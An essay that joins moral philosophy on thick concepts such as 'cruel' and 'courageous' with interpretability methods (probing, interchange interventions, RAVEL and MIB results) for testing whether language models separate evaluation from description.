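Yablo (2012), in *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence*, tries to work out when subtraction succeeds. Scientific theories are full of numbers, and philosophers who doubt that numbers exist would like to keep what a theory implies about the physical world, "mathematics aside". Mark Colyvan had objected that removing the mathematics could be like removing the hobbits from *The Lord of the Rings*. Yablo agrees that it could be, but isn't yet persuaded that it is. Subtraction does seem to work in simple cases. "The number of dragons is zero" implies that the number zero exists, and setting that aside leaves the claim that there are no dragons. Morton (2014), reviewing Yablo's later book *Aboutness*, gives the example of describing something as like a telegraph but without the wires, where hearers know roughly what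 to keep.

Yablo's method is roughly to extrapolate. We find what makes the full claim true in cases where the subtracted part holds, then look for the same thing in cases where that part fails. For cruelty, we ask what distinguishes cruel acts from other bad acts. If the answer is that the agent enjoys someone's pain, we can then ask whether anyone enjoys another's pain in an act that isn't bad. That would select one remainder from the many. But if cruel acts have nothing in common except their cruelty, there is nothing to extrapolate, as with red.

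Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge is like red in this respect. Knowing something entails that you believe it and that your belief is true. Philosophers had spent decades looking for the extra condition that turns true belief into knowledge. Williamson replied that these entailments give no reason to expect one, at least not one we could specify without already relying on the concept of knowledge.

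Harcourt and Thomas (2013), in *Thick concepts, analysis and reductionism*, make this kind of claim about thick concepts when they compare selfish and bad to red and coloured. In their view, anything good is good in some particular way, just as anything coloured is some particular colour, and when we learn that an act is good in a particular way, we learn that it is good.

The comparison with colours has difficulties besides the example of the over-generous supervisor. Olson asks whether "selfish" is supposed to be a determinate of "bad", of "wrong" or of both. Also, a single act can be both selfish and cruel, whereas nothing can be both red and blue all over. And colours differ in hue, saturation and brightness, so inseparabilists need to explain in what respects thick concepts differ. Purely evaluative respects, such as being positive or negative, strong or weak, seem too few to distinguish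 honesty from courage. If the differences are descriptive, it is harder to deny that thick concepts have descriptive parts.

### What separabilists offer instead

A separabilist who wants more than a trick has to supply a description that people can understand without the thick concept. Elstein and Hurka's simplest example is the slur "Kraut", which they take to mean "German" and to condemn Germans for being German. People can understand "German" without the contempt, and it alone determines whom the slur applies to. They concede that "courageous" doesn't work like this. In the analyses they go on to give, evaluation helps determine what the thick word applies to.

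Stephan Burton's analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to "selfish", relies on the phrase "in virtue of". On this analysis, an act is selfish if it is bad in a certain way in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself before others. Joining the two conditions with "and" would be too weak, because an act would then count as selfish if it put the agent first and was bad for an unrelated reason, such as breaking a promise.

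The description here is putting oneself before others, which we can understand without having the concept of selfishness. Runners do this whenever they try to win a race, and people don't object. The description can also be true of bad acts that aren't selfish, so it need not be a remainder in the sense of the ten-act example. Combining it with "bad" gives "selfish" only if we add that the act is bad because the person puts themselves before others.

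Burton allows that putting oneself first is not always bad. Keeping a benefit for yourself may not be selfish if it would do two other people as much good each, but it may be selfish if it would do the same for seven. Such details decide whether the word applies, but they aren't part of its meaning. The encyclopedia's objection is that something must determine which details matter. If only a person who already understands selfishness can tell, the analysis is circular. Elstein and Hurka depart from Burton for a different reason. On their reading, Burton denies that even a more precise description could capture all and only the instances that make an act bad. This means giving up a principle they want to keep, that whatever makes one act bad would make any other act with the same features bad.

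They offer two patterns of analysis of their own. One leaves some of the description unspecified. A distribution of goods is "distributively just" if it is good and has certain unlisted properties that make any distribution with them good. The only restriction is that these must be properties that distributions have as distributions, such as giving everyone an equal share. We can understand what it is for a distribution to have a certain shape without the concept of justice. The restriction also rules out some uses of the word, since helping a stranger may be generous but isn't distributively just. It does not settle whether equal shares or shares in proportion to merit are just. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can therefore use the same concept and disagree about which distributions it fits, because they disagree about which properties make distributions good.

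Elstein and Hurka analyse "lewd" along the same lines, adapting a proposal of Allan Gibbard's. On their analysis, a lewd act is wrong because it goes beyond certain limits on sexual display, and the meaning of the word doesn't fix where those limits are. Gibbard's own version uses a special feeling of shock and censure instead of "wrong". That may fit the word better, but separabilists would then have to identify the feeling without describing it as the one people have towards lewd things.

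Jonathan Dancy objects that a description can't be unfinished in this way. He argues that any amount of descriptive meaning is enough to be the whole meaning of some term, and so could stand alone as a neutral concept. Elstein and Hurka agree that the description in "distributively just" picks something out, but they think it picks out all distributions, not only the just ones. That seems enough to answer Dancy's objection.

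If we try to isolate the descriptive part of "distributively just" by deleting "it is good" from the analysis, what is left still refers to properties that make distributions good. The remainder is therefore evaluative, even though the analysis is separabilist.

Elstein and Hurka's other pattern is for virtues and vices, and it puts a second evaluation inside the description. An act is courageous if it is good because it involves accepting harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than their lives. Someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is merely foolhardy. Elstein and Hurka call the judgement that the act is good a global evaluation, because it applies to whatever the word applies to. The judgement that the goal is good is an embedded evaluation.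 In the Spartans' case, it concerns Greek civilisation, which would have been worth preserving even if no war had threatened it.

They use the same pattern to answer Putnam's challenge about cruelty. They take cruelty to involve causing some evil out of desire for it or indifference to it. This excludes Putnam's surgeons, who normally neither wanted the pain they caused nor were indifferent to it, and includes the person who debauches a talented youth, because the loss of a talent is an evil. The analysis doesn't use "cruel" or a synonym, but it is not purely descriptive, because "evil" is itself a thin evaluation. It is intelligible on its own because one can judge pain or wasted talent to be an evil without having any view about cruelty.

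Inseparabilists can challenge that last claim. Perhaps we must already understand courage to tell whether a goal is good in the way that courage requires. Elstein and Hurka reply that this would make the connections between virtues mysterious. If saving Greece was a good enough goal to make fighting for it courageous, it was also good enough that refusing a bribe to stop fighting showed integrity. One concept of goodness explains both judgements. Harcourt and Thomas doubt that such judgements favour thin concepts, and think that explaining them leads only to other, related thick concepts. Elstein and Hurka explain more simply why courage and integrity go together in this case, but that does not prove that goodness comes first.

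Their sketch of courage is also incomplete, because they don't say whether the goal must actually be good or whether the agent need only believe, through no fault of his own, that it is. On the stricter reading, a soldier who risks his life for a bad cause he sincerely believes is good is not courageous, though many people would say he is.

On Kyle's expansion view, a thick concept is a thin one with a modifier attached, so the description needs no separate clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "Shaq is agile", which can mean that he is agile for a basketball player, and "Chuck is ready", which can mean that he is ready for work. Similarly, Kyle suggests that to be courageous is roughly to be true to a good cause despite risk. You can understand "despite risk" without knowing what courage is, although "good cause" adds another evaluation.

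The main objection is that the suggested meaning of "courageous" also fits many reckless acts. Someone who charges a machine gun alone is true to a good cause despite risk, even if waiting an hour would have won the position safely. Kyle offers the wording only as an approximation, and he could require the cause to be worth the risk. That would bring his analysis close to Elstein and Hurka's, which compares goods and evils.

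On Kyle's view, subtraction also looks like the wrong way to find the description. "For a basketball player" sets the standard of agility, and by itself it is neither true nor false of Shaq. If thick concepts are built this way, removing the thin concept may leave a modifier with nothing to modify, even though the thick concept has parts.

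## What would make the remainder a concept in its own right?

The remainder is a concept in its own right only if the network can use it regardless of valence. Suppose the remainder for "cruel" is meant to represent that someone inflicted pain for its own sake. The network should then be able to distinguish such acts from others whether the valence is bad or good. This criterion is functional because it depends on what later layers do with the remainder, which the vector alone doesn't show.

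Two very small networks illustrate the problem. Both represent an act by the same pair of numbers, (v, d), where v is valence (−1 for bad and +1 for good) and d measures how much pain the agent inflicted for its own sake (say, 1 for a taunt and 2 for torture). Each network's output is its answer to a neutral question, "Was pain inflicted for its own sake?", with a higher number meaning a stronger yes. Network A outputs d. Network B outputs max(0, −v) × d, which equals d for a bad act and 0 for a good one.

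| Act | Vector (v, d) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taunt, condemned | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Torture, condemned | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| A taunt, praised | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Torture, praised | (1, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The praised acts might be those of a king whom a chronicler admires for tormenting his captives. Network A still distinguishes the taunt from the torture. Network B gives 0 for both, as it would if nobody had been hurt.

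The valence part, the remainder, the angles and the score of any probe depend only on the vectors, which are the same in both networks. The remainder is (0, d) in each, and a probe with weights (0, 1) recovers d from it without error. Yet only network A can use d at either valence, so no calculation on the vectors alone can show that the remainder is an independent concept. Ablating valence doesn't make B's remainder usable. With v = 0, network B outputs 0 for every input, although a probe can still recover d.

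Network B is ordinary, since a single ReLU, a very common kind of unit, gives the same four answers by outputting max(0, d − 2(v + 1)).

Real networks will often fall between A and B, so it helps to measure how much the answer changes when d goes from 1 to 2. In A it changes by 1 at both valences, while in B it changes by 1 for condemned acts and by 0 for praised ones. A network that answered d − v would give 2 and 3 for the condemned acts and 0 and 1 for the praised ones. Its answers are biased, because it rates condemned acts as more painful than praised acts with the same d, but d makes the same difference at both valences. The remainder therefore affects the answer independently of valence, and valence distorts the result.

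### Why the question has to be neutral

If the question were "was it cruel?", network B's pattern would not be evidence for or against separability. On a simple conjunctive analysis, an act is cruel if it is bad and inflicts pain for its own sake. A network that followed this analysis would answer max(0, −v) × d, because an act that isn't bad isn't cruel, however much pain it involves. Separabilists who accept the analysis and inseparabilists who think that "cruel" entails "bad" both predict that the answer will fall to zero when the valence changes from bad to good. Network A could answer this question exactly as B does and still answer d when asked about pain, so only the neutral question distinguishes the two networks.

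Neutral questions are hard to write. "Inflicted" already sounds a little like an accusation, and Putnam would say something similar about "suffering". A researcher can reduce the risk of loaded wording by asking the question in several ways, such as "did he hurt her only because he wanted her to be in pain?", and checking that the results agree. For "lewd", they could ask whether a dancer undressed in front of an audience.

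The right question also depends on which analysis is being tested. Elstein and Hurka's account of cruelty contains the word "evil", so a question taken from it would not be neutral. Their account of "distributively just" leaves open which distributions are just, so a network's failure to separate "did everyone get an equal share?" from approval would not count against that account.

A language model may also answer correctly without using the remainder. If a passage says that a man burned a prisoner's hand and laughed, the model can draw on those words directly when it answers. It might then answer correctly at both valences even if the remainder at the word "cruel" had no effect. The test therefore has to show that the answer depends on the remainder.

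### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when an internal state represents something rather than merely correlating with it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into tests for parts of a neural network. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding presents these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

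A successful probe is enough to show information. If Z is the property and h the activation vector, the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information. If half the passages describe pain inflicted for its own sake, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the remainder carries at least 0.8 bits.

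Networks A and B both pass this test, and so might a remainder that only identifies the word "cruel", since a probe can guess from the word what probably happened. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to deal with this by measuring what a representation adds to a baseline. In its case study, the baseline was a fixed vector for each word. After accounting for that baseline, properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought. For "cruel", the baseline could include both the valence part and the identity of the word, so the test would count only what the remainder adds about the particular act.

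Even this would not show that the network uses the information. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one particular artefact, the view through a microscope lens. They then tested it on images, adding the lens to a growing share of the melanomas. As the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the linear probe's score for the lens reached 12% of the total for all 18 concepts. Their own method, which estimates how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the others, gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers. The lens showed up in early layers because it was in the images, but the network filtered it out in later ones. Similarly, a description of pain could be readable in a middle layer of a language model without affecting the model's output.

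Harding tests whether a network uses information about a property by altering the activation vector so that probes for that property become less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions as before. If the network uses the information, its output should then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is". Erasing whether the subject is singular or plural should split that probability between "is" and "are". If the probability moved to "was" instead, the intervention would have disturbed something else. Similarly, erasing the information about pain should make the model's output less definite about whether anyone inflicted pain for its own sake, without changing whether it treats the act as bad.

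In the small networks, we can erase d by replacing it with its average, 1.5. Network A then outputs 1.5 for all four acts, so it no longer distinguishes taunts from torture. Network B also outputs 1.5 for both condemned acts, but its outputs for the praised acts stay at 0. So B uses d only for condemned acts. A researcher who tested B only on those acts would conclude that B, like A, represents pain inflicted for its own sake.

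This matters because Harding defines representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that building the task into the criteria makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. The objection is serious for a philosopher interested in concepts, since we expect a concept to be available for more than one purpose. But we can make Harding's test as demanding as we like by choosing a broad task. If the task includes neutral questions about both praised and condemned acts, A passes on all of them and B on only half.

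Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the suspected error. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If the model accepts the sentence once the activations are changed to represent a noun, that supports the explanation. Similarly, a model might say that Putnam's surgeon hurt his patient for the sake of hurting him. If this error comes from the remainder, correcting the remainder should correct the answer.

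By this test, network B's mistake about the praised torture is not a misrepresentation of d. The value of d is 2, as it should be, and the mistake comes from the later step that multiplies d by zero.

Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs among the conditions. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its own purposes, and *Representation in large language models* drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, keep the condition but point out that when a network departs from a simple rule in a few cases, we can say either that it follows the rule and sometimes makes mistakes, or that it perfectly follows a more complicated rule. They suggest that the simpler rule may still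 explain more, for instance if the larger system treats the departures as errors and tends to correct them.

Network B's answers can be described in two ways. They may be inaccurate reports of whether someone inflicted pain for its own sake, or accurate reports of whether someone did so in a bad way. An inseparabilist would prefer the second description, on which B has something like the concept of cruelty and no neutral concept of inflicting pain. Further training might help decide between them. If correcting B on a few praised acts led it to answer correctly about many others, the first description would look better.

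Geiger and colleagues also warn that it is easy to find representations if we are free to redescribe a system however we like. They consider a task with two pairs of objects, in which the system must determine whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One circuit first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Another calculates the final answer directly from all four objects. It also records whether the first pair matches, but doesn't use that record. The second circuit never computes whether the second pair matches, though researchers can infer this by comparing its record of the first pair with its final answer. The remainder could likewise be a quantity that researchers can calculate from the network's state but that the network never uses.

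### Free recombination

Harding's conditions apply to parts of a system, but another well-known condition applies to thinkers who have concepts. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argued that anyone who can think that John is happy and that Harry is friendly must also be able to think that John is friendly and that Harry is happy. More generally, a thinker must be able to apply every concept they have to anything they can think about. Evans called this the generality constraint. He meant it as a claim about abilities and did not assume that a thought is made of separate pieces in the head, so the constraint doesn't require the remainder to be at a right angle to valence or to occupy its own neurons.

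A model that has a neutral concept of inflicting pain for its own sake should be able to apply it to a king, a nurse or a child. It should also be able to represent the claim that the nurse didn't do this, or the question of what would follow if she had. Since good is also a concept, the model should be able to combine the two and represent someone as inflicting pain for its own sake and acting well. Three agents, two valences and the presence or absence of such pain give twelve combinations. Network B, extended to cover the agents, would have a different vector for each of the twelve, but its answers about a praised act would be the same whether or not the act involved such pain.

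Evans allowed exceptions for combinations that make no sense, such as a friendly number. An inseparabilist might suggest that "good because it inflicted pain for its own sake" also makes no sense. Most of us find that thought repellent, but we understand it, and several of the Marquis de Sade's characters defend it. The suggestion is more plausible for "cruel and therefore good", but that phrase contains the thick concept itself, so it doesn't test the remainder.

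Some philosophers think full generality is too much to require. Peter Carruthers, writing about insects, has argued that a creature can have concepts if it can recombine them in some ways, even if it can't combine each with all the others. On this weaker view, d might count as a concept in network B, since it could combine with kings, nurses and children as long as their acts were bad. But d would then be the concept of badly inflicting pain for its own sake, which is close to cruelty. Separabilists need a neutral concept, so the remainder has to recombine with valence in particular. Researchers can test for this with combinations they held back when fitting their probes.

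### Correlated things can still be distinct

Cruelty and badness are correlated in any representative body of text, because people usually condemn those who inflict pain for its own sake. This correlation doesn't show that the two can't be separate concepts in a network trained on such text. Height and weight are correlated too, and we can easily tell them apart. Harding notes that correlated properties can have different vehicles in a network, and that the same activations can carry information about uncorrelated properties.

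Some definitions of separate features are nevertheless statistical. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of the space divides it into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, so that

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

A feature may consist of independent parts, as a location consists of latitude and longitude. Or it may be a mixture of cases that never occur together, such as breeds of dog, at least one of which takes up fewer dimensions than the whole. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can divide it in either way. Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so researchers also measure how much information the two parts, a and b, carry about each other at the rotation that best separates them. In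 GPT-2, the days of the week came out as a likely irreducible feature, lying in order around a circle.

This definition can be wrong in both directions about whether a feature separates into evaluation and description. Suppose first that valence v and pain d vary continuously, have the same variance, and follow a joint normal distribution in which worse acts tend to involve more pain. The covariance of v + d and v − d is Var(v) − Var(d), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the feature is reducible. But its independent parts are v + d and v − d, and neither is an evaluation or a description.

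Now suppose that v and d fill a square, so every combination occurs, but painful acts are more often bad. Independent parts that vary continuously can fill a square only if the axes run along its sides, so v and d are the only candidates. Because they are correlated, no rotation splits the feature into independent parts, and the feature is irreducible. Network A could still use d at any valence.

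In addition to their statistical tests, Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved problems such as which day comes a given number of days after another. They found evidence that the models calculate with the circle as a unit. An argument that cruel is inseparable in a network would need this kind of evidence too.

Wang and Jordan propose a statistical condition that tolerates correlation in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021). They count features as disentangled if they generate the data and don't causally affect one another. Such features may still share a cause, as an animal's genes can influence both its fur colour and its number of legs. Wang and Jordan assume that the shared cause can make some combinations rarer but can't rule any out. They then prove that disentangled features have independent support, meaning that every value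 of one can occur with every value of the other:

$$\mathrm{supp}(Z_1,\dots,Z_d) = \mathrm{supp}(Z_1)\times\dots\times\mathrm{supp}(Z_d).$$

If two features can occur in any combination of their values, a plot of those values fills a rectangle, though perhaps unevenly. In the example given of features that violate this condition, being a rabbit rules out a sea background because rabbits don't swim.

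Independent support fits the dispute about thick concepts better. Of the 32 possible remainders in the world of ten acts, it rules out only the two trivial ones: "cruel", which is never true of an act that isn't bad, and "if bad, then cruel", which is true of every such act. Each of the other 30 is true of some bad acts and false of others, and the same holds among the acts that aren't bad. Independent support therefore gives no reason to prefer "causes great distress" to the remainder about gardens and loans.

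Wang and Jordan state that independent support is necessary but not sufficient. In the example of the two small networks, all four combinations of v and d occur, but B still can't use d in praised acts.

Independent support also affects what a researcher can find out. Wang and Jordan tested a method for learning reliable features on photographs of faces, including sets in which moustaches appeared only on men. Those sets can't show what a moustache contributes on a woman's face. If two features always occur together, their method captures neither. Harding similarly concludes that if two properties are closely enough correlated in the training data, it may be indeterminate which of them a network represents. If one sometimes occurs without the other, she recommends experimenting on the inputs where this happens. Such inputs are easy to find for "lewd", since many writers describe sexual display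 with approval. Approving descriptions of cruelty are rarer, so a failure to separate valence from description there could reflect a shortage of examples.

### Hue, brightness and the speed of sorting

Psychologists studying perception met a similar problem. Garner and Morton (1969) distinguished zero correlation from a second kind of independence, in which people perform as well with two sources of information as they would if they handled each separately. Wendell Garner's later experiments tested whether people can attend to one dimension of an object and ignore another. He called two dimensions separable if people can do this and integral if they can't. Colour and shape are separable for adults, whereas hue and brightness are integral.

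Any colour can be given coordinates for hue, brightness and saturation, just as any activation vector can be given a valence part and a remainder. The coordinates describe the colour correctly, but they don't show whether someone can judge its hue without being affected by its brightness. In a typical experiment to test this, people press one key for blue and another for purple as fast as they can. Only the hue varies in some blocks of trials, while both hue and brightness vary in others. If people could ignore brightness, they would be equally fast in both kinds of block.

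Burns, in *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty* (2016), ran a version of this experiment with 30 students and eight colour patches. Ten students sorted by hue, ten by brightness and ten by saturation. When only the relevant dimension varied, they took 454 milliseconds on average. When one irrelevant dimension varied too, they took 511 milliseconds, and their accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.2%.

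Blocks with an irrelevant dimension contain four colours and the simpler blocks contain two, so people may slow down in the four-colour blocks just because they are less sure what will come next. To address this weakness in the comparison, Burns added blocks in which both irrelevant dimensions varied together, still with only four colours. The average rose again, to 530 milliseconds. The number of colours can't explain this increase, but the colours that shared a key were also less alike, which may have slowed people down. Niv and colleagues later used a different design and also concluded that variation in the irrelevant dimension causes the delay. They found no sign that uncertainty about the next stimulus contributed.

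The students still gave the right answer more than nine times out of ten. Integral dimensions are therefore closer to the network that answered d − v, in which valence distorted the answer but did not remove the information, than to network B, where d and v are fused and the answer about pain disappears when the valence is good. If people were slower to say whether an act inflicted pain for its own sake when praise and blame also varied, this would show that they find evaluation hard to ignore, but they might still have a neutral concept of inflicting pain.

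Whether two dimensions are separable can also depend on who perceives them. Smith and Kemler (1977) describe an experiment in which Bryan Shepp and Karyl Swartz asked children to sort cards by colour or by shape. Fourth-graders were equally fast whether or not the other dimension varied. First-graders were slower when it varied independently and faster when it varied in step with the one they were sorting by, as adults are with hue and brightness. Both groups sorted the same kinds of cards, so describing the colours and shapes on them would not have revealed this difference.

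## Does changing the valence leave the description in place?

If later layers can use the remainder at any valence, a researcher should be able to swap matching parts of the activations for two acts and change only one thing about each act. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces part of its activation with the same part from another input, the source. Nothing else about the run changes, so any change in the answer must come from the replaced part.

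1. Write two passages that differ in both valence and description. In the base, a chronicler condemns a king for torturing his captives for pleasure. In the source, a chronicler admires a king for taunting his.
2. Run the network on both passages and record the activation vectors at the words that name the act.
3. Run the base passage again, with the source's valence part in place of its own.
4. Ask an evaluative question, such as "does the chronicler approve?", and a neutral one, such as "how much did the king hurt his captives just because he wanted them in pain?"
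5. Run the base passage a third time, now with its own valence part and the source's remainder, and ask both questions again.

If **b** and **s** are the base and source vectors and **u** has length one and points along the valence direction, step 3 replaces **b** with

$$\mathbf{b} + (\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}.$$

If the network keeps evaluation and description separate, swapping the valence part should change only the evaluative answer, and swapping the remainder should change only the descriptive one.

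Networks A and B from the previous section show how the test works. Both represent an act as (v, d), where v is valence and d is the amount of pain inflicted for its own sake. Suppose both also answer the evaluative question by outputting v. The base is the condemned torture, (−1, 2), and the source is the praised taunt, (1, 1).

| Vector | Evaluative answer, both networks | A's descriptive answer | B's descriptive answer |
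|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered base, (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| With the source's valence, (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| With the source's remainder, (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Network A passes whether we swap the valence or the remainder. Network B passes only when we swap the remainder, because it loses its answer about pain once the valence is good. We can therefore tell the two networks apart with a single swap of the valence, which we could not do with any probe.

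### What a one-way result would mean

Network B's result suggests that the remainder is not a neutral concept, but isn't conclusive by itself. The network that answered d − v would also fail the valence swap, because its descriptive answer would fall from 3 to 1, even though d makes the same difference to its answers at both valences. We can distinguish the two networks by swapping remainders between two praised acts, which changes the answer by 1 in the d − v network and leaves it at 0 in B.

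Swapping the valence might instead leave the description unchanged, while swapping the remainder changes both answers. This could be because the remainder still contains some valence, or because later layers compute the evaluation from the description, just as a reader might expect a chronicler to be less shocked by a taunt than by torture. Separabilists can accept the second explanation. Elstein and Hurka, for instance, hold that acts are good or bad because of their other features, so they would expect changing those features to affect the evaluation.

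Sometimes swapping the valence changes only the evaluative answer, and swapping the remainder changes nothing. In that case, the model's description probably comes from other words in the passage, so the valence swap could not have changed it. The test therefore needs both swaps.

If neither swap has any effect, there are several possible reasons. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or components that are normally inactive may take over when the vector changes, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The passage itself also matters. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four families of language models. They approximate the effect of a small push **v** on the probability of the words that express a concept as a product of three numbers:

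$$\sigma_p(J\mathbf{v})\;\times\;\sigma_p(\mathbf{r})\;\times\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(\mathbf{r},\,J\mathbf{v}).$$

J is again the Jacobian, so J**v** is the change in the output scores. The list **r** has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviation σ and the correlation are taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities p. If the correlation is negative, a direction that normally promotes a concept suppresses it.

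σ(**r**) depends only on the passage and equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is 0.5 but about 0.1 when q is 0.99. So if a model already assigns a 99% probability to the king wanting his captives in pain, a small push will hardly change that probability, even if the push carries descriptive information. Researchers should therefore include passages where the descriptive answer is uncertain. Otherwise, a description may seem to survive the swap only because the model already assigned it such a high probability.

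The test may also fail because of how the activation was split. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that tests of this kind assume that different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, which may not be true of real networks. If the direction for causing suffering overlaps with the valence direction, swapping the valence part also changes some of the description, and a different choice of remainder might have passed the test.

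### Scoring change and stability together

An intervention that does nothing leaves the description in place, so a useful score must also reward the intended change. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores interventions this way, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. It does not cover ethics, but the problem of isolating one attribute from others is the same.

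Suppose we think that some part of the vector at "Paris" holds the city's continent. We give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that part with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". We then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the model should still answer "French". The Cause score for an attribute A is the proportion of swaps after which the model gives the source's value when asked about A. The isolation score, Iso, is the proportion after which it still gives the base's value when asked about something else, averaged over the other k − 1 attributes:

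$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr[\text{answer about } A = A_{\text{source}}], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Pr[\text{answer about } B = B_{\text{base}}].$$

The benchmark's overall score is the average of the Cause and isolation scores. Swapping the whole vector does badly because it brings over Tokyo's language, country and time zone along with its continent. Even a perfect swap would score near 100% on Cause and near zero on isolation, for an average of about 50%. Doing nothing would give roughly the reverse, and the same average. In Llama2-7B, the whole-vector swap scored 40.5% on held-out entities and 39.5% on held-out prompts. The best method scored 60.1% and 65.6%, a more modest result when compared with the 50% or so for doing nothing.

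The most successful methods do not start from a direction found by comparing averages. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to look for a set of directions that produces the intended answer when swapped. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also penalises any change in the other attributes. For cities that neither method had seen in training, the results were:

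| Method | Cause (%) | Isolation (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Training for isolation improved isolation by 38.5 points but lowered Cause by 15.9 points. A valence direction chosen because it leaves descriptions unchanged might likewise have less effect on evaluation.

Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. MDAS could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its language from its country, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried did poorly on these pairs. Inference might explain the result for country and language, because someone who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would expect Parisians to speak Japanese. But it does not explain the result for latitude and longitude well, because knowing one tells you little about the other.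 Correlation in the world therefore does not fully explain entanglement in a network.

The benchmark also shows that the information a probe can read from a model may differ greatly from the information the model uses. A linear probe could read a city's continent from layer 7 with 96% accuracy, even for new cities. Yet when Huang and colleagues swapped the directions that such probes rely on, at layer 16, the model's answer changed as intended only 21% of the time. Isolation for a city's country also rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, out of 32 layers. A researcher who tried only an early layer might therefore wrongly conclude that the attributes were inseparable.

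### Later results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of interpreting neural networks, repeated part of this work with newer models. They kept three attributes of cities and balanced the test, so that half the prompts asked about the swapped attribute and half about another. A whole-vector swap then tends to get one half right and the other half wrong. At its best layer it scored between 53% and 62%, depending on the model and the attribute. DAS did best, with these scores at its best layer:

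| Model | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 83 | 64 | 70 |

For a city's country, this was only 10 or 11 points better than swapping everything.

The same benchmark also tests whether methods can isolate the carry in addition. To add 17 and 25, people usually add the 7 and the 5, write down 2 and carry 1. If a model does this too, we should be able to take the carry from "30 + 47", which is 0, put it into "17 + 25", and get 32. No method did this reliably. The results for Gemma-2 were at chance, and the best score for Llama-3.1 was 65%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions can capture. If we failed to separate the description in "cruel" from its valence, the same two explanations would be possible.

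In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why isolation fails. They used MDAS to look for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that held only a city's language. Swapping the part they found gave the intended result on only 14.3% of held-out examples. They then searched for groups of cities within which almost any two could swap this part with the right results. They found two clear groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with about 98% accuracy. The other cities formed a mixed group with very low accuracy.

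The 98% shows less than it seems to, because when two cities have the same language, a correct swap should change nothing, so a part with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the experiment as a whole, that MDAS can isolate an attribute by collapsing its representation. Someone testing "cruel" could make the same mistake with a direction that carries only the difference between mild and strong disapproval. Swapping it would leave the description in place but would not turn condemnation into praise. The two passages must therefore differ in valence, and a high isolation score means little without a high Cause score.

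Grouping the inputs can also reveal a pattern like network B's. In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small model to work out whether "(P and Q) or R" is true. One part of its activations held only R, but it seemed to hold the final answer because swaps gave the right result about 78% of the time. R is the same as the final answer whenever "P and Q" is false. An overall score for network B would likewise average its results for condemned and praised acts, and a researcher might attribute the failures to noise unless they grouped the swaps by valence.

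### Vectors that no passage produces

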